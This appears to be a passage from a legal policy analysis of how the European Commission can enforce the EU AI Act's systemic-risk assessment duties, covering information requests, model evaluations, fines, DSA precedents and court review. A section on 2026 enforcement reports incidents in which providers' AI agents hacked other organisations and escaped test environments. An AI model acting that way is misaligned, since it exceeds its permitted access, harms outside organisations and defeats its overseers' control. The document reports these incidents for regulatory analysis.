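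| The method used, with reasons | Measures 3.3 and 10.1; for non-signatories, the duty to demonstrate adequate means | Strong / fair | A short justification is enough |
| A method chosen by the Office | None | Very weak / very weak | Providers may choose any method that meets the standard |
| Assumptions about use and integration | Measure 7.3; for non-signatories, Articles 55(2) and 91 | Strong / fair | The level of detail should match the risk |
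| Other assumptions that decide the result | "Any information relevant" in Measure 7.3; for non-signatories, Articles 55(2) and 91 | Fairly strong / fair | The drafters named only assumptions about use and integration |
| The risk with and without safeguards | Measure 7.3; for non-signatories, the duty to assess and mitigate in Article 55 | Strong / fair | The comparison concerns tests of the AI model |
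| The effect of varying other assumptions | Measures 4.1 and 7.2; for non-signatories, only the general duty to assess risk | Fair / weak | A provider can set a wide margin by judgement |
| A new numerical probability | None; Measure 3.4 allows words | Weak / weak | The provider may choose the format |
| Numbers the provider already has | Article 91, and Measure 7.3 for signatories | Strong / strong | Rough internal figures are not necessary for assessing compliance |

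## From a weak risk model to an order, a fine and a court

If a provider answers the AI Office's questions poorly or not at all, the Commission's options depend on what it can prove. Suppose a signatory submitted the three-sentence filing on ransomware attacks against hospitals, and a reviewer at the Office considers it inadequate.

| Stage | What the Commission must show | What the provider risks |
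|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Nothing | Closer attention |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Why it needs the information | A fine for refusing or misleading |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | That the information is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | A fine for refusing access |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | For safeguards, a serious concern raised by an evaluation | New safeguards, restriction or recall, and a fine for refusing |
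| Binding commitments (Article 93) | No infringement, but the provider has to offer them | New proceedings if it breaks them |
| Fine (Article 101) | An infringement, committed intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### From a conversation to a formal request

The reviewer would start with a technical compliance dialogue and might ask what stops a criminal group from building a working attack. The provider could answer in two extra pages, and the matter would probably end there. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not sufficient.

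If the provider declines to explain, the Commission can send a request for information about the specific gap in the filing. The provider might truthfully reply that it never considered a group that hires an expert. The Commission can't fine it for a correct and complete answer, but it can use the answer as evidence later. If the provider instead wrote an analysis after receiving the request and presented it as part of its original assessment, the reply would be misleading. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading reply alone, as Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

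The Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, because only a request made by formal decision obliges it to answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for AI providers, in which the Commission sends a second request before fining anyone. But Article 101 doesn't distinguish between simple requests and those made by formal decision, so a provider that ignores the first request can't be sure of receiving a second before it is fined.

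### Testing the AI model

The provider's admission leaves the Office without information it needs to assess compliance, which is one ground for evaluating the AI model under Article 92. The other ground is the need to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office has to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model on either ground.

The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, contains the detailed rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The access can extend to source code, model weights and everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do.

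In the hospital case, testers with this access could disable the safeguards and measure how much the AI model helps a skilled attacker spread through a network, a step on which the provider had no evidence. Testing the AI model could not establish whether hospital staff can fall back on paper records or how many groups would attempt an attack. An evaluation therefore provides evidence for only some parts of a risk model.

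The result could also help the provider. If it showed that the AI model gives attackers little help, "unlikely" would have been correct, though only by luck. The provider might still have failed to assess the risk, but few courts would be eager to uphold a large fine when the conclusion was correct. If it showed that the model gives attackers a lot of help, the Commission would have the evidence it needs for the next stage.

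The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared staff or ownership, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These checks are sensible but could rule out some of the best-informed people. For example, METR has a team with access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, which normally comes with a contract.

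### Requests that work like orders

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from providers, but these requests are in practice orders, because ignoring one can lead to a fine. They don't expressly extend to the duty in Article 55 to assess systemic risk. However, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model, and the European Commission's text of the article sets no condition for this beyond "necessary and appropriate".

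The Commission may therefore have the power to order the AI model off the market but not to order a better risk model. It could try to get the better risk model indirectly, by asking the hospital provider to restrict its AI model in the EU until it has assessed the risk properly. The provider would answer that a restriction is disproportionate when only an analysis is missing. The Commission could reply that the Act gives it no lighter measure, but the legislators made that choice, and a court might not let the Commission compensate for it with a heavier one. A restriction would be much easier to defend if an evaluation had also found a real danger.

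The implementing regulation seems to offer another way round the gap. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping an AI model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement of the Act. This includes infringements of Article 55. However, the Commission gave itself this power in its own regulation. The Act authorises it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine, and a provider could argue that a sales ban is neither. That is a serious argument, and the Commission would take a considerable legal risk if it used interim measures over a thin document rather than in an emergency.

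Commitments are a more promising way to get new risk modelling. During a structured dialogue, a provider can offer to take mitigation measures, and the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by changing their behaviour without admitting a breach. The hospital provider might commit to keep its filters on for every customer and not relax them until an outside reviewer has checked a full risk model of the attack. The Commission probably couldn't order that review, but a provider that had offered the review would have no reason to challenge it.

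If the provider broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed. It is less clear whether the Commission could also fine the provider directly for the breach, because Article 101 mentions measures "requested under Article 93", and the Commission doesn't request a commitment.

### The fine and its ceiling

Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

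Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. Article 101 contains no such rule. The figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

The difference could affect whether a provider hands over its risk model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million and 1% is €200 million. If the lower ceiling applied to withholding documents, a company with a weak risk model might risk a €200 million fine rather than hand over evidence that could lead to a €600 million one. A single ceiling removes that incentive. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15% of a year's revenue.

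These are maximums. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice.

Before it fines the hospital provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider can then see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. These redactions would complicate a case arguing that competitors model the same attack far better, because the Commission would rely on the competitors' confidential Model Reports. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read the full reports, but its own risk modellers, who would know best whether the comparison was fair, could not.

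The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a breach continues, the five years begin only when it stops, so a provider can't use up the period by leaving an inadequate assessment uncorrected. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

At the end of July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its powers, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents in which the companies' AI agents had hacked other organisations. The officials had not decided whether to follow up formally, according to Euronext. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

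More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions were about copyright. Providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions on safety. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that these covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, how providers handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not send requests to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

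In September, a Commission spokesman said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By October it had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Virkkunen confirmed in an interview reported in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026).

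OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

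Little of this concerned risk modelling. None of the topics Virkkunen listed in August was about how providers work out the ways their models could cause harm. The November question about changed risk assessments comes closest, because a company that had modelled loss of control would have to explain whether its risk model included escape from a test environment and what it had assumed about the barriers. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received extra questions about Article 55 in August, some of which may have concerned risk modelling. But the Commission has not publicly faulted any provider's risk model.

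That could change if the investigations open. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that some people think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such research, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of this limit.

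The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being internal once an AI agent reaches another company's computers. The providers could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape isn't a planned trial. The providers have the better argument on the Act's wording, but the Commission has the better one on the exemption's purpose, because the exemption is meant to protect harmless research rather than attacks on outsiders.

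But this dispute matters much less for a weak risk model. If a signatory's Model Report did not account for an escape that happened during testing, the Commission could challenge the report without claiming any power over the test.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission has more experience of finding fault with risk assessments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to critically affect those risks. The Commission supervises these platforms directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

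In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu's October 2024 risk assessment was inaccurate and relied on general industry information instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. In a mystery shopping exercise, the Commission's testers had also found a high risk that customers would come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. Temu had the right to inspect the file and reply before the Commission made any decision.

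The other cases vary in how much assessment the platform had done:

| Platform | The Commission's objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, April 2024 | TikTok launched a rewards programme without first submitting a risk assessment | TikTok withdrew the programme, and the Commission made this commitment binding in August 2024 |
| AliExpress, June 2025 | It underestimated the risk of illegal products | The Commission made commitments on other matters binding, and issued a preliminary finding on this one |
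| TikTok, February 2026 | It did not adequately assess harm from addictive features, and disregarded signs of compulsive use | A preliminary finding, to which TikTok could reply |

TikTok Lite was the simplest case, because the Commission only had to point out that a document was missing. It opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme, and the case was over in 105 days. Disputes about the quality of an existing assessment took longer. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and took nine months to reach a preliminary finding. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the design of X's verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the quality of a risk assessment.

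The objection to Temu's general information would also be a strong objection to the hospital filing, whose three sentences contain nothing specific to the provider's AI model. Any competitor could have submitted the same text. The objection that TikTok disregarded signs also has a close equivalent in the Code, which requires signatories to take into account the information they have gathered. If a provider's own tests showed that its AI model could help an attacker move through a network, and the provider left those results out of its risk model, the Commission could make much the same complaint.

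However, the DSA requires risk assessments to be "specific to their services" and requires platforms to keep the supporting documents. Article 55 of the AI Act contains neither rule, so the Commission would have to argue that a generic text is not an assessment of the model's risks at all. Platforms also need an independent audit every year, which gives the Commission a second opinion before it starts investigating. The Commission can buy toys from Temu and have them tested, but it can't observe an attack that hasn't happened. The nearest substitute is an Article 92 evaluation, which covers only some of the steps.

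### What the EU courts would check

A provider can challenge a fine or a requested measure in the EU's General Court, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that all the Commission's decisions under the Act are open to review. Bringing a case doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a provider might have to keep its AI model off the market while it waits for a judgment.

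In competition cases, the Commission must prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The AI Act doesn't set a different rule for fines. The Commission might point out that a provider outside the Code has to "demonstrate" adequate means of compliance. A court would probably accept that such a provider must produce and explain its assessment, but would still expect the Commission to prove that the assessment was inadequate.

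The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The EU courts have held in competition cases that a company meets this condition if it could not have been unaware of what made its conduct unlawful, even if it didn't know it was breaking the law. A signatory that chose one published method over another could claim to be unaware that its risk modelling lacked something, but one that promised to model cyber offence and then submitted three sentences would struggle to claim this.

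Legal certainty is the provider's best defence where the case depends on the words "state of the art". EU law requires a clear legal basis for any penalty, but the courts don't require perfect precision. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court of Justice accepted that a company may need professional advice to foresee the consequences of its conduct. AI companies can afford good advice, but good advisers would disagree here, as the experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop did.

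The Commission can avoid part of this problem by basing its case on the Article 55 duty to assess systemic risk, as it probably must anyway. It could then use the Code as evidence of what providers themselves regard as an assessment. "Assess" is also vague, but a company can foresee that a bare assertion doesn't count as an assessment.

The courts defer more to the Commission on technical questions. The leading case is *Pfizer* (T-13/99), from 2002. The Council of the EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because bacteria might become resistant to it and to similar medicines for people. Pfizer, which produced it, argued that the science didn't support the ban. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk, but the court upheld the ban. When an institution has to make complex scientific assessments, judges look only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers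 or a clear excess of discretion, and don't replace the institution's view with their own.

*Pfizer* also set limits that would matter for AI. The institution can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, and its risk assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow. If it departs from its scientific advisers' opinion, it must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The Commission would therefore find it hard to justify rejecting a provider's method that the Scientific Panel considered respectable. It would also look odd if the Commission's analysis of the hospital attack were less structured than the one it demanded from the provider.

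Later judgments made the review stricter. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. In *Chalkor* (2011), on a copper tube cartel, it held that judges reviewing a fine can't rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. Deference would therefore help the Commission more when it defends a restriction that protects the public, as in *Pfizer*, than when it defends a fine.

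The court has full jurisdiction over the amount of the fine, so it can cancel, reduce or increase it. A judge who agreed that the hospital assessment was inadequate could still decide that the Commission had set the fine too high. This makes it less risky for a court to uphold a first finding of infringement.

### Which case would be easiest to win

The Commission's best case would be against a provider with no structured risk model. The main evidence would be the provider's filing and its answer that nothing more exists. The Commission would not have to settle any scientific dispute or prove that the AI model is dangerous. The provider could argue that it had assessed the risk informally, or that its tests had ruled the danger out. The second defence could succeed if the tests covered a capability that every pathway needed. Otherwise the Commission would probably win against a signatory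 of the Code, and would have a reasonable chance against a non-signatory.

The Commission would have a harder case if the provider had only left out a sensitivity analysis. It would have to show that the omission left the risk unassessed, which it could do only where a doubtful assumption decides the result. The port example would qualify, because the plausible range for the number of attempts extends well past the point where the verdict changes. The Commission would have a good case if the provider had that range in its own files but left it out of its report. If the Commission had to produce the range itself, the two sides' experts would argue over it, and the provider would get the benefit of the doubt.

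The Commission would be least likely to win a case alleging that a provider used the wrong method. It would have to prove what the state of the art was when the provider filed its report, that the provider's method fell behind it, that a careful company could have known this, and that the choice of method made the whole assessment inadequate. There is no validated method to compare against, so the first two points alone could take a court years to decide. Guidance published long enough before the report would considerably improve the Commission's chances, though the provider could still try to show that its own method was as good.

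The port provider made a mistake within its method by multiplying average chances, which roughly halved its estimate of the harm. The Commission could show that this figure is wrong by repeating the calculation from the provider's own inputs, without having to prove that Bayesian networks are state of the art. But it should pursue missing models before arithmetic errors, to avoid encouraging providers to be vague.

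### Whether the AI Office has the staff

With about a dozen providers and four specified systemic risks, the Office has about 48 risk models to review, plus any updates and models of further risks. That is more than one for each member of the AI Safety unit, which also deals with incidents, evaluations and security. According to Agence Europe, the unit's technical expertise is particularly in cybersecurity. The Office is therefore best equipped to challenge a risk model of the hospital attack, and must rely more on contractors and the Scientific Panel for models of biological weapons or manipulation.

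The European Commission says the Panel's members include specialists in risk assessment methods. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most have jobs elsewhere. They can advise on a difficult file, but they can't replace staff who read every file. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides some help, and by September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

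Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Even if the Commission fills every post it plans to add in 2027, the Office's two relevant units will have only about 111 people. The AI Omnibus, as Christoph described it before its adoption, also makes the Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own models and for AI systems in very large online platforms.

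Pour Demain also co-signed an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. The letter argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. In risk modelling, for example, a reviewer can see in an afternoon that a filing has no pathways, but may need weeks to find out whether 80 attempted attacks a year is a fair assumption. A contested fine would take far more work, and the companies contesting it can hire as many experts as they need.

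The Commission also faces political pressure. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026. Because the Commission has few staff and its opponents are expensive to fight, it would have good reason to bring its first case on risk modelling against a provider that had submitted almost nothing.
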